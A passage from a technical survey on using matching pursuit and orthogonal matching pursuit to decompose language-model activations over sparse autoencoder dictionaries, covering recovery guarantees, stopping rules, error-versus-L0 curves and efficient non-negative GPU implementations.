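μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

With 2,304 dimensions, as in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, and 32,768 atoms, the lower bound on coherence is 0.020. The coherence guarantee therefore covers at most 25 active atoms, even for a dictionary that reaches this bound. That is near the bottom of the typical range of 20 to 200 that SAEBench gives. A smaller dictionary would not help much, because the bound depends mostly on d once n is several times larger than d.

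Real activations also have an error term, which the exact recovery condition doesn't allow. Tropp showed that, even with this error, if μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, the length of OMP's residual is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest that any k atoms could achieve. In the ideal dictionary, the coherence version of this result holds up to k = 16, where the factor is almost 10, so the guarantee is weak. A related theorem is more useful in practice. Under a similar condition, OMP keeps picking atoms from the best k-atom approximation as long as its own error is much larger than that approximation's error, so early picks are more trustworthy than late ones. Tseng (2009), in *Further results on stable recovery of sparse overcomplete representations*, sharpened the bounds for noisy signals, again for dictionaries whose atoms are close to orthogonal.

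### Random dictionaries

All these guarantees cover every combination of k atoms, including the unluckiest. Tropp and Gilbert (2007), in *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, asked instead how often OMP succeeds on one given combination when the dictionary is random. In the notation used here (theirs swaps the roles of some letters), OMP recovers the combination with probability above 1 − 2δ if:

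d ≥ Ck ln(n/δ)

The constant C is at most 20 and falls to about 4 when k is large, and δ can be anything between 0 and 0.36. The theorem assumes that the dictionary's entries are independent Gaussians, that the activation is an exact combination of k atoms, and that the dictionary was drawn independently of the activation. The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k, rather than roughly k² as under the coherence bound.

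OMP did even better in their simulations. They set all the non-zero coefficients to 1, which they considered a hard case, and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of sizes. With 256 atoms in 100 dimensions, OMP recovered 16 active atoms in 90% of trials and 20 in about half. To succeed 99% of the time with k active atoms out of n, OMP needed about 2k ln n dimensions, both when n was 256 and when it was 1,024.

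The table applies these results to 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the sizes tested. For the second row, the largest overlap among half a billion pairs of random atoms is about 0.125.

| Dictionary | Source of the limit | What it covers | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Coherence bound | Every combination | 25 |
| Random | Coherence bound | Every combination | 4 |
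| Random | Tropp and Gilbert's theorem, with C = 4 | A given combination, 99% of the time | about 38 |
| Random | Trend in their simulations | A given combination, 99% of the time | about 110 |

The last three rows describe the same kind of dictionary. Most of the difference between 4 and 110 comes from dropping the requirement to succeed on every combination of atoms.

Recent theory on superposition has made the same shift, from guarantees for every combination of atoms to guarantees for a given combination, for linear readouts, which resemble the first step of a pursuit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that handling every combination requires on the order of k² log(n/k) / log k dimensions, and that on the order of k² log n is enough. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that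 on the order of k log n is enough for a given combination and a random dictionary, as it is for OMP. With all coefficients equal to 1 and a cut-off of 0.5, Vompa's bound covers about 18 atoms at the sizes in the table, compared with 38 for OMP. Both figures are only lower limits on what the methods can do, but they suggest that pursuit's advantage on typical activations is much smaller than the gap between k² and k would imply.

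That advantage also varies by feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates features that some linear decoder can predict almost perfectly from those that need a nonlinear one. The second group is the only one where a better selection method reveals something that no one-pass linear readout could. Vompa argues that a language model could contain many features of this second kind, because transformers can in principle decode iteratively. This partly answers Bricken and colleagues' worry that a pursuit might find features the network can't use, although nobody has shown that trained models decode this way.

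### Signs and sizes of the coefficients

The coherence bound is pessimistic because it uses the worst case, where every overlap changes an outside atom's score in the same direction. If 25 atoms each have a coefficient of 1 and an overlap of 0.02 with the outside atom, they change its score by 0.5 at worst. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is 0.1.

Schnass (2018) proved a version of this for fixed dictionaries in *Average performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) for sparse approximation*. The theorem assumes that the coefficients have random signs and that each is at most α times the size of the one before, with α below 1. OMP then succeeds with high probability if kμ² log n is smaller than a constant times 1 − α. The number of atoms in the signal, k, can therefore grow as 1/μ² instead of 1/μ.

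The decay matters because OMP's residual depends on which atoms it has already picked. If all coefficients have the same size, OMP may pick the true atoms in any order, so a proof has to cover 2ᵏ possible partial supports. Far fewer can occur if the coefficients decay, because OMP then picks atoms roughly from the largest coefficient to the smallest. Schnass tested this with 128-dimensional signals made of 2 to 48 atoms, varying α from 0.75 to 1. The number of atoms at which OMP broke down depended on α as the theorem predicts. When noise was added and the coefficients decayed quickly, OMP recovered every atom whose coefficient was above the noise level.

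Decaying coefficients help even when their signs aren't random. Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014), in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, proved that for strongly decaying coefficients the requirement μ < 1/(2k − 1) relaxes towards μ < 1/k, and that no guarantee based on coherence alone can do better. For the ideal dictionary above, this raises the limit from 25 atoms to at most 49. *Signal-Dependent Performance Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Exact Sparse Recovery* (2020) gives a similar result for random dictionaries, but it requires steep decay at these sizes. To guarantee recovery of 26 atoms with 99% probability, each coefficient must be 1.3 times the next, which makes the largest about 700 times the smallest.

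Vompa found that the coefficients of language-model activations decay strongly, which favours greedy methods, while those of vision encoders are flatter, which narrows the gap between methods. The assumption of random signs is harder to defend. SAE coefficients are all positive, so any cancellation has to come from the inner products between atoms. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December" in Vompa's example, can point in similar directions. An outside atom that overlaps positively with one of them probably overlaps positively with the other too, which is how greedy selection picked c over a and b.

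### Near-duplicates in learned dictionaries

Learned dictionaries don't spread their overlaps evenly, as an ideal dictionary would. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured each atom's similarity to its nearest neighbour in several SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were well above those of random directions, and in some SAEs between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. With μ = 0.97, the coherence bound guarantees recovery only when a single atom is active (k = 1).

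Near-duplicates break the exact recovery condition too. If a true atom has a near-duplicate with a cosine of 0.97, the near-duplicate's sum starts at about 0.97, which leaves only 0.03 for its overlaps with all the other true atoms before the sum reaches 1. In 2,304 dimensions, about eight other active atoms are enough to use up that 0.03, even if their directions are random. Choosing the near-duplicate barely changes the reconstruction, so the harm may be slight. But it matters if the two atoms have different interpretations, and the algorithm may use a second pick to correct the small difference between them.

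Michaud and colleagues examined one SAE more closely and found that all these neighbours were dead, meaning that the encoder never activated them in a run of more than 250 million tokens. A pursuit doesn't use the encoder, so it can still pick dead atoms, and it is sensible to remove them from the dictionary first. In their SAEs for the vision model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of atoms had very similar neighbours, possibly because the L1 penalty does little to discourage duplicates.

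Training can produce overlap in other ways. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs that used too many or too few atoms per activation mixed correlated features into the same atoms, and the average overlap between atoms was lowest at the correct L0. Feature absorption, in which a specific atom takes over part of a general one, also makes related atoms overlap. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of atoms that point in almost opposite directions. A pursuit with signed coefficients can replace one with the other by flipping the sign, so they act as near-duplicates unless coefficients have to be non-negative.

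Average overlap is a poor substitute for these measurements. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the inner products in ordinary SAE dictionaries for vision models cluster sharply around zero, but a few near-duplicate atoms would hardly change that pattern. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examines the average squared interference in the best linear readout of a dictionary, which can't go below the square of the Welch bound. Random dictionaries came within 0.05% of this minimum. All 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders, were further from it than random ones of the same shape, by up to 20%. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model were within 0.7%, so most of the excess seems to come from what the trained model represents rather than from SAE training. Reaching the minimum still doesn't guarantee that the right atoms can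 be found, because several copies of the same perpendicular axes reach it exactly and no method can tell the copies apart.

Therefore, none of the guarantees for ideal or random dictionaries applies directly to a learned one. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is "poorly understood" whether SAE dictionaries meet the conditions under which a noisy activation has a unique sparse code.

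### What L1 methods do differently

The main alternative to greedy selection is to choose all the coefficients at once by minimising their total absolute size. Basis pursuit does this while requiring an exact reconstruction:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x − b

The lasso allows some error and charges for it:

minimise ½‖x − b − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Both problems are convex, so a solver can find the global optimum, and both optimize over all atoms jointly. Tropp showed that the exact recovery condition is also sufficient for basis pursuit, but basis pursuit can succeed where the condition fails. In the three-atom example, a + b is the only exact code, so basis pursuit returns it directly.

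Tropp and Gilbert describe a more general advantage of basis pursuit, which is that one random dictionary is very likely to work for every sufficiently sparse activation. With OMP, the dictionary is very likely to fail on at least a few. But in Schnass's experiments, basis pursuit did better than OMP when the coefficients were of equal size and worse when they decayed quickly, because faster decay helped OMP and made no difference to basis pursuit.

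For activations, the requirement of an exact reconstruction is a serious drawback. An activation with any error term generally needs as many atoms as it has dimensions to reproduce it exactly, so the practical choice is the lasso. It isn't immune to distractors. For a + b and any λ between 0 and 1/3, the lasso's solution is:

(1 − 3λ)a + (1 − 3λ)b + 3λc

With λ = 0.1, this is 0.7a + 0.7b + 0.3c. The lasso includes c because replacing parts of a and b with c lowers its objective. A smaller λ reduces this mistake but doesn't remove it. For λ between 1/3 and 4/3, the lasso uses c alone.

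The lasso also shrinks coefficients towards zero, as the same penalty does in SAEs, even with no distractor nearby. For example, a coefficient of 1 on an atom perpendicular to all the others becomes 1 − λ. Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in toy models of superposition, where a nonlinear decoder suppresses small interference but also shrinks the real values. OMP's least-squares refit doesn't cause this shrinkage. A final refit like that of Choi and colleagues removes the shrinkage from the lasso, and in the three-atom example it also sets c to zero.

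### Testing a particular dictionary

Computing the sums in the exact recovery condition for the support a pursuit returns takes little compute. If OMP had stopped after picking c and a in the example, the sum for the missing atom b would have been 2, a clear warning because the condition requires every sum to be below 1. This check is useful only for short codes. With random atoms in 2,304 dimensions and a support of k atoms, a typical outside atom has a sum of about k/60, so beyond 60 atoms the condition fails for most of the dictionary even where OMP still usually succeeds.

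For longer codes, a simulation is more informative. It builds a test signal from a chosen support in the real dictionary, using coefficients and an added error of realistic size, and runs the pursuit on that signal. The score is the share of the chosen atoms that the pursuit recovers or, as in Schnass's experiments, the number it selects correctly before its first mistake. The supports should be sets of atoms that are active together on real text or images, because supports drawn uniformly at random would mostly contain unrelated atoms and make the pursuit look more reliable than it is.

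## How many atoms to take

A pursuit keeps adding atoms until a stopping rule ends it, and each new atom reduces the error whether or not it means anything. No number of atoms is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to know roughly what a token represents can accept a large error and use a dozen atoms, while putting the reconstruction back into the model requires a small error and may take hundreds. The user has to choose how much error to accept for fewer atoms, and the stopping rule applies that choice to millions of activations.

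### How fast the error falls

By the energy split derived earlier, each MP pick removes a share m² of the remaining energy, where m is the absolute cosine between the residual and the atom picked. OMP removes at least as much. If the cosine were the same at every step, MP would leave a share (1 − m²)ᵗ after t steps:

| Cosine at every step | Removed per step | Left after 20 steps | Left after 85 steps | Steps until 10% is left |
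|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 15% | 0.03% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 44% | 3% | 57 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 82% | 43% | 230 |

In practice the cosine changes from step to step. An activation made of 25 perpendicular atoms of equal size has a cosine of 0.2 with each of them, but the cosine rises as the residual shrinks, and the residual reaches zero after 25 picks. The cosine can also fall. In *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit*, Klusowski and Siegel (2023) constructed a worst-case dictionary for which the length of MP's residual shrinks only as about n^(−0.182) after n steps, while other greedy variants achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the residual's length takes about 45 times as many steps at the first rate and four times as many at the second.

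The cosine also has a floor, because some atom always aligns slightly with the residual by chance. If the residual is pure noise in 2,304 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random atoms typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so picking that atom removes 0.8% of the energy. In 768 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.15 and the atom removes 2.4%. The last row of the table is therefore close to what a pursuit achieves by fitting noise.

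### A fixed number of atoms

The simplest rule is to take k atoms for every activation. This sets L0 directly, makes the results easy to compare with a TopK SAE's, and gives every activation in a batch the same number of steps. *Support Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit in the Presence of Noise* (2015) says OMP is usually studied this way, with K steps on a signal made of K atoms, but that K is often unknown in applications and many signals are only approximately sparse.

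A fixed k has the drawback of giving easy and hard tokens the same number of atoms. Suppose half of all activations contain 10 perpendicular atoms of equal size and the other half contain 70. With k = 40, the first kind gets 30 extra atoms, which can only fit noise, and the second kind has 43% of its energy unexplained. A rule that gave them 10 and 70 atoms would have the same average L0 and explain both.

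Two SAE designs address this by varying k. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to predict a text's complexity from its activation and sets the number of latents based on that prediction, so complex texts get more latents by design. *SoftSAE* (2026) is better evidence that complex inputs need more latents, because it learns the number during training, and the result still correlates closely with the complexity of the text or image. A pursuit can vary k without any training by stopping at a different step for each activation.

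### Thresholds on the residual

An absolute threshold stops the pursuit when the residual's length falls below a fixed value. This makes sense when the size of the noise is known. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) describes an image-denoising method that bases this threshold on the noise variance and a hand-tuned constant.

Because activations vary in length, a fixed threshold on the residual's length leaves a different fraction of the energy in each. *SynthSAEBench* gives its artificial activations an average length of 28, to match one layer of the small language model Pythia-160m. At that length, a threshold of 9 leaves 10% of the energy, which takes 56 picks at a constant cosine of 0.2. An activation ten times as long must be reduced to 0.1% of its energy, which takes 169 picks, and one shorter than 9 gets no atoms. Many language models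 produce a few extremely long activations, often at the first token of a text.

A relative threshold stops the pursuit when ‖r‖² falls to a fixed share of ‖x − b‖², say 10%. Activations with the same cosines to the dictionary atoms then get the same number of atoms, whatever their length. But if an activation of length 280 has 99% of its energy along one direction and the dictionary contains that direction, the pursuit stops after one pick. The residual still has length 28, as long as an ordinary activation. The absolute threshold would handle this case well, because the first pick would remove the excess length and the pursuit would then continue as it does on an ordinary activation.

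Relative thresholds also assume that the dictionary can explain the same share of every activation. If 20% of an activation's energy is error that no small set of atoms can represent, a 10% threshold forces the pursuit to fit half of that error. *Sparse but Wrong* discusses an SAE design that adds latents until the code's norm is close to the activation's. When the atoms are nearly perpendicular, this amounts to a relative threshold, and the design seems to produce a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical.

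### Stopping at the noise level

Cai and Wang (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery With Noise*, analysed a rule based on the best atom's score instead of the residual's length. Suppose the entries of the error term e are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. The inner product of e with any atom of length 1 then also has standard deviation σ. Among n atoms, the largest of these inner products is usually below σ√(2 ln n), so OMP stops when:

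max |⟨r, aⱼ⟩| ≤ σ√(2 ln n)

For 32,768 atoms the limit is 4.56σ. Noise alone still exceeds it about 15% of the time if the atoms overlap little. Cai and Wang therefore allow a higher limit, σ√(2(1 + η) ln n), where η is zero or more. They prove that OMP then returns exactly the right k atoms with probability at least:

1 − k / (n^η √(2 ln n))

With η = 0 and 32,768 atoms, this bound on the probability is 1 − k/4.56, which is negative for five or more active atoms and so guarantees nothing. With η = 1, the limit rises to 6.45σ and the probability is almost 1. The theorem also requires the coherence bound from the previous section, and every coefficient must be at least twice the limit divided by 1 − (2k − 1)μ. For 10 active atoms in the ideal dictionary with 2,304 dimensions, that minimum is about 21σ. Learned dictionaries with near-duplicates don't meet the coherence bound, so the theorem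 doesn't cover them, but the limit is still a sensible starting point.

This rule can detect much weaker atoms than a threshold on the residual's length. Cai and Wang's length threshold is σ√(d + 2√(d ln d)), which is 50.7σ in 2,304 dimensions. Noise alone has a typical length of 48σ, so the pursuit can stop while the residual still contains an atom with a coefficient of 16σ. That atom's score would easily exceed the 4.56σ limit on the best score.

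They also show that, under the same coherence bound, OMP picks only correct atoms until it has found all those with coefficients above a threshold that grows with √k. Stopping slightly late can therefore add false atoms at the end of the list, but it loses none of the important ones. A stricter limit can keep out all false atoms, but it misses more of the weak true ones.

For activations, σ is unknown. *Signal and Noise Statistics Oblivious Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2018) describes the standard approach when k is unknown, which compares the residual with the expected noise power, but this also requires σ. One workaround is to treat the current residual as if it were all noise and estimate σ as ‖r‖/√d. The stopping rule then depends only on the cosine m, and the pursuit stops when m falls to √(2 ln n / d), which is 0.095 for 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions.

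The estimate is too high while the residual still contains many true atoms. For example, an activation made of 120 perpendicular atoms of equal size has a cosine of 0.091 with each, so the pursuit could stop before picking any. This can happen above about 110 such atoms, which is also the number that the trend in Tropp and Gilbert's simulations gave for random dictionaries.

The error in a real activation is also unlikely to be Gaussian. Ramírez and Sapiro note that even for images, a significant part of the error comes from the model's failure to fit the clean data. Such error has structure, and an atom can match structure better than it matches noise, so a limit of 4.56σ may let in false atoms. The simulation in the previous section can help set the limit, because it shows the score at which the first wrong pick tends to occur.

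### Counting bits

Minimum description length, a criterion from information theory, favours the code that describes the whole activation, to a given precision, in the fewest bits. Adding an atom reduces the number of bits needed to describe the residual, but describing the atom also takes bits.

Ramírez and Sapiro built a pursuit that minimizes the number of bits needed to describe each signal. For a code that uses k of n atoms, they count log₂ n bits to state k, log₂ (n choose k) bits to identify the atoms, one bit for each coefficient's sign, and further bits for the coefficients' magnitudes and the residual. At each step, the algorithm tries changing each coefficient by its atom's inner product with the residual and keeps the change that gives the smallest total. It stops when the total no longer falls, so k can differ between signals. On images, continuing until no atom had a significant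 inner product saved only 0.004 bits per sample and took about three times the computation.

The criterion is closely related to the noise level. If the noise is Gaussian, removing energy E from the residual saves E / (2σ² ln 2) bits. Specifying one atom out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so adding an atom shortens the description only if E is above 20.8σ², which means a coefficient above 4.56σ. This threshold is Cai and Wang's limit with η = 0. Using seven more bits to encode the size of the coefficient raises it to 5.5σ. Later atoms take fewer bits under Ramírez and Sapiro's count, because it ignores the order in which atoms are picked. The 50th atom adds only 9.4 bits to the description of the support, so the threshold falls as the code grows.

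It still requires a noise level or a precision at which to record the residual. Digital images have a natural precision because pixel values are whole numbers, but activations have none. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid this by fixing the error in advance and comparing only SAEs that reach it. Their estimate of the description length is:

L0 × (B + log₂ n)

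The number of bits needed is L0 × (B + log₂ D), where B is the number of bits per coefficient and D is the number of atoms. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 atoms, an L0 of 65 and B = 7 needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers of the activation. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every possible 128-token text has an L0 of 1 and needs about 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them.

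The same paper trained SAEs of different widths on handwritten digits until all had the same error. Those with the lowest L0 learned atoms that resembled whole digits, and those with the highest learned small fragments. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. So the lowest L0 at a given error is not necessarily the most useful. *Sparse but Wrong* notes that comparing description lengths this way can't be used to choose the L0 for an SAE of a given width, because the SAEs must have equal errors. Ramírez and Sapiro's criterion can be used to choose k for a given dictionary, because it includes the residual in the description length.

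### Drawing and reading the error curve

An error-against-L0 curve shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of atoms. Drawing one involves running the pursuit on a few thousand activations not used to learn the dictionary, up to the largest k of interest, and recording the residual energy after every pick. The average residual energy at each k, divided by the variance, is then plotted against L0 with a logarithmic vertical axis.

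One run per activation is enough because the sets of chosen atoms are nested. As Cai and Wang note, OMP's set grows at each step, so its first 20 picks are the same whether it stops at 20 or 100. Its coefficients change with each refit, so they have to be stored at each k or recomputed. MP's sets are nested too, unless a coefficient returns to exactly zero, but MP can pick an atom more than once, so the horizontal axis has to count distinct atoms instead of steps. If the scores and residuals are also stored, the user can try any of the threshold and noise-level stopping rules later without rerunning the pursuit. Costa and colleagues note that, similarly, the number of atoms their autoencoder takes can change without retraining.

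The best set of k + 1 atoms need not contain the best set of k atoms. For the activation a + b in the previous section's three-atom example, the best single atom is c, but the best pair is a and b. OMP picks c first and must keep it at k = 2. The curve therefore shows how well the pursuit does with k atoms, and a different set of k atoms from the dictionary may do better.

On a logarithmic axis, a constant cosine gives a straight line, and the slope shows how much each pick contributes. If one more atom lowers the error from 20% to 19.2%, it removes 4% of the remaining error, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.2. A fall from 20% to 19.8% corresponds to a cosine of 0.1, which in 2,304 dimensions is hardly better than fitting noise. A bend where the curve flattens towards that slope is a reasonable place to stop, but averaging can hide it. In the earlier example with 10 or 70 atoms per activation,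 the average curve bends at 10 and at 70, but not at the average of 40. Curves for individual activations are a useful check.

Comparing methods at unequal L0 is misleading because the one with more atoms nearly always has the lower error. If every atom picked has a cosine of 0.2 with the current residual, 40 atoms leave 20% of the energy and 60 leave 9%, even though the picks are equally good. It is fairer to compare errors at the same L0, or the number of atoms each method needs to reach the same error. Even when the average L0 is equal, a method that can vary k between activations has an advantage over one that can't, so it helps to report the distribution of L0.

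A lower curve doesn't show that a dictionary is better, either. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this with artificial activations containing 11 active features on average. With L0 limited to 5, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while an SAE trained at that L0 reached 2.73 by mixing correlated features into the same atoms. In SAEs with 32,768 atoms for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, signs of this mixing increased sharply below an L0 of about 200. Simple classifiers that used a few latents to detect a concept also worked best near that L0. The figure of 200 applies to the L0 used in training, so taking 200 atoms from a dictionary trained at an L0 of 40 would not undo the mixing.

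*SynthSAEBench* found a related problem with SAEs that use MP as their encoder. At a fixed L0 of 25, representing the same features in fewer dimensions lowered the explained variance of every other type of SAE but raised that of the MP versions, although they recovered the true features less well. The dictionaries had adapted to MP in training, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a pursuit overfits with a fixed dictionary. When L0 was raised, the latents of the SAEs in the benchmark missed fewer occurrences of the true features but were active more often when the feature was absent. An error curve shows the improvement in reconstruction but not these false activations.

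## How to implement pursuit efficiently with non-negative coefficients

Scoring the atoms takes most of the computation in a pursuit. Each step computes the inner product of the residual with every atom by multiplying the residual by the whole dictionary. With 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 atoms, that takes 2 × 2,304 × 32,768 operations, or about 151 million, counting multiplications and additions separately. An SAE's encoder does one such multiplication per token, while a pursuit with 85 steps does 85, for a total of 12.8 billion operations. The rest of each MP step takes far less computation, with about 66,000 operations to find the best score and about 4,600 to update the residual.

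### Storing the inner products between atoms

When MP subtracts c times an atom a from the residual, the score of any other atom a′ changes by a predictable amount:

⟨r − ca, a′⟩ = ⟨r, a′⟩ − c⟨a, a′⟩

MP can therefore compute the inner products between all pairs of atoms once and store them in the Gram matrix G = DᵀD. After the first step, it updates the scores by subtracting c times the selected atom's row of G. In the four-atom example, the scores start at 2.6, 2.2, 0 and 0.48, and the row for d₁ is 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. Subtracting 2.6 times this row gives 0, 0.64, 0 and 0.48, which matches the earlier result without using the dictionary again.

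Each later step takes about 131,000 operations instead of 151 million. All 85 steps take 162 million in total, slightly more than one encoder pass. The saving in time is smaller on a GPU, because GPUs multiply large matrices much more efficiently than they fetch a different row for every token.

The table has 32,768² entries and takes 4.3 GB at four bytes each. Computing it takes about 2.5 trillion operations, and using it saves that many after about 200 tokens. The memory grows with the square of the number of atoms, so 131,072 atoms would need 69 GB, and the 16 million latents of the GPT-4 autoencoder would need about 1,000 terabytes. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, recommend this method mainly for dictionaries in which most pairs of atoms are perpendicular. But they were considering dictionaries such as Fourier bases, for which a fast transform already makes scoring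 quick. Learned dictionaries have no fast transform, so the table is worthwhile even though few of its entries are zero.

The table helps less during training, because every update to the dictionary makes it out of date. With batches of 4,096 tokens, recomputing it adds about 600 million operations per token, and the saving falls from a factor of 79 to 17. With batches of 256, the table saves only about a quarter of the operations.

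### Refitting the coefficients in OMP

After each pick, OMP refits the coefficients by solving a system of equations with the matrix D_SᵀD_S. Solving k equations from scratch takes time proportional to k³, but each pick adds only one row and one column to the matrix, so most of the previous work is reusable.

The usual way to reuse earlier work is a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix D_SᵀD_S as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. When OMP picks a new atom a, it solves Lw = D_Sᵀa for w and adds the row (wᵀ, √(1 − ‖w‖²)) to the bottom of L. It then solves two more systems, one with L and one with Lᵀ, to get the new coefficients. All three systems are easy to solve because the unknowns can be found one at a time. The update takes time proportional to k².

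In the example, L is just the number 1 after OMP picks d₁. For d₂, w is 0.6 and the new diagonal entry is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, the length of the part of d₂ that is orthogonal to d₁. The first system is:

u₁ = 2.6

0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ = 2.2

This gives u₂ = 0.8. The second system, 0.8z₂ = 0.8 and z₁ + 0.6z₂ = 2.6, gives the correct coefficients 2 and 1.

A QR factorisation stores the orthogonal parts themselves, scaled to length 1. OMP then updates the residual by subtracting its projection onto the newest part, and only has to solve for the coefficients once, at the end. However, QR uses more memory. At 85 atoms and these sizes, it stores about 0.8 MB per token, compared with 15 KB for the Cholesky factor.

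*Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad, 2008) gives formulas for the total number of operations. For 85 atoms at these sizes, OMP with Cholesky updates takes 12.9 billion operations, and the refits account for less than 0.3% of them. By this count, OMP takes about as many operations as MP, and the scoring is again the part to speed up.

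Their method, Batch-OMP, does this with the Gram matrix. It computes the initial scores Dᵀ(x − b) once, and after each refit it obtains the new scores as:

Dᵀr = Dᵀ(x − b) − G_S z_S

Here G_S contains the columns of G for the chosen atoms. OMP changes every coefficient at each refit, so it needs all k of these columns, whereas MP needs only one. The total is 397 million operations per token, or 2.6 encoder passes. After about 200 tokens, the table has again saved as much computation as it took to build.

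Batch-OMP can stop at a given error even though it never computes the residual. OMP's residual is orthogonal to the reconstruction, so by Pythagoras' theorem the residual's squared norm is ‖x − b‖² − zᵀGz. In the example, this is 7.4 − 6.76 = 0.64 after the first pick and 7.4 − 7.4 = 0 after the second.

### Why GPUs are slow at the refit

OMP is much slower on a GPU than its operation count suggests. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) timed it on an ordinary SAE with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, selecting 64 atoms per token. On the same GPU, the encoder processed about 2.2 million tokens per second and OMP processed 207. That makes OMP about 10,900 times slower, compared with the factor of 65 predicted from the operation count. The code may explain part of this difference, because Mendoza-Smith designed it for dictionaries whose atoms are mostly zeros.

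Exact refits are slow on a GPU mainly because their steps must run in order, and a GPU is fast only when it can do thousands of calculations at once. Each unknown in a triangular system depends on the one before it, and each pick depends on the previous refit. Google DeepMind avoided exact refits for this reason and because of how the solvers access memory.

Processing many tokens together helps, because their pursuits don't depend on each other. In *Efficient batched CPU/GPU implementation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Python*, Lubonja, Præsius and Tran (2024) put the residuals of a whole batch into one matrix and score them with a single multiplication, which they found two to eight times faster. Their fastest version also works with the inverse of the Cholesky factor, so it can use ordinary multiplications instead of solving triangular systems. It decomposed 1,207 face images in 0.11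 seconds on a GPU and 1.2 seconds on a CPU, compared with 1,443 seconds for the standard Python library scikit-learn. But with 32,768 atoms and 85 picks, the fastest version would need about 11 MB of memory per token, or 11 GB for a batch of 1,024, in addition to the Gram matrix.

Another option is to pick several atoms before each refit. Mendoza-Smith found that picking four at a time made OMP four times faster on a dictionary whose atoms had only seven non-zero entries each. The ratio of the residual's length to the activation's rose only from 0.458 to 0.465. Those atoms rarely share non-zero entries, so they interfere little with each other. In an ordinary SAE dictionary, picking several atoms at once risks taking both members of a near-duplicate pair, because picking the first doesn't lower the second's score until after the refit.

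### Keeping the coefficients non-negative

SAE training almost always produces non-negative codes. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) note in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* that the encoder's activation function enforces this, and that a latent counts as active only when its value is above zero. The TopK SAEs that Mendoza-Smith trained could in principle have kept negative values, but they never did.

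Requiring non-negative coefficients makes the decomposition easier to interpret. Researchers usually infer an atom's meaning from the inputs on which its coefficient is largest. If an atom stands for French text, a coefficient of −0.5 has no clear meaning, since the SAE never gives the atom a negative coefficient. It doesn't mean "not French", because most English text has a coefficient of zero. The constraint is less natural for other dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues allow negative coefficients in their method, which uses recorded activations as atoms.

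For MP, the constraint applies to the coefficients and not to the steps. As the four-atom example showed, MP gets stuck if it can only pick atoms with positive scores, because it then can't correct an overshoot. A better rule lets an atom's coefficient fall, but not below zero. If the atom has score g and coefficient z, the allowed change is:

δ = max(g, −z)

This change lowers the residual energy by 2δg − δ², and MP picks the atom with the largest reduction. An unused atom with a negative score has δ = 0, so MP never picks it. At the third step of the example, d₁ has a coefficient of 2.6 and a score of −0.384, so MP can make the full correction.

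To keep coefficients non-negative, OMP must pick the atom with the largest positive score, stopping if there is none, and refit with non-negative least squares. Ignoring negative scores is safe because the refit has already reduced the chosen atoms' coefficients wherever that improves the fit.

Setting negative coefficients to zero after an ordinary refit is not equivalent to refitting with non-negative coefficients. For the activation (0.4, 1, 0) and the same four atoms, ordinary OMP picks d₂ and then d₁, and returns 1.25d₂ − 0.35d₁ with no error. Setting −0.35 to zero leaves 1.25d₂, with a residual energy of 0.1225. But 1.25 was the best coefficient for d₂ only alongside −0.35d₁. The best non-negative coefficient for d₂ alone is 1.04, which lowers the residual energy to 0.0784. Non-negative OMP would instead pick d₄ second and return 0.977d₂ + 0.131d₄, with a residual energy of 0.065. The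 constraint therefore reduces accuracy, and it can bring in an atom that signed OMP wouldn't have used.

Non-negative least squares also complicates the Cholesky update, because an atom can drop out of the support when its coefficient reaches zero. Many implementations use an approximate iterative solver instead.

### Gradient pursuit step by step

Gradient pursuit replaces the refit with a single step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Blumensath and Davies designed it for signals so large that storing a factorisation was impractical. Google DeepMind adopted it because it needs only matrix multiplications, and adapted it to non-negative coefficients:

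1. Set r = x − b and set every coefficient to zero.
2. Compute the score gⱼ = ⟨r, aⱼ⟩ of every atom.
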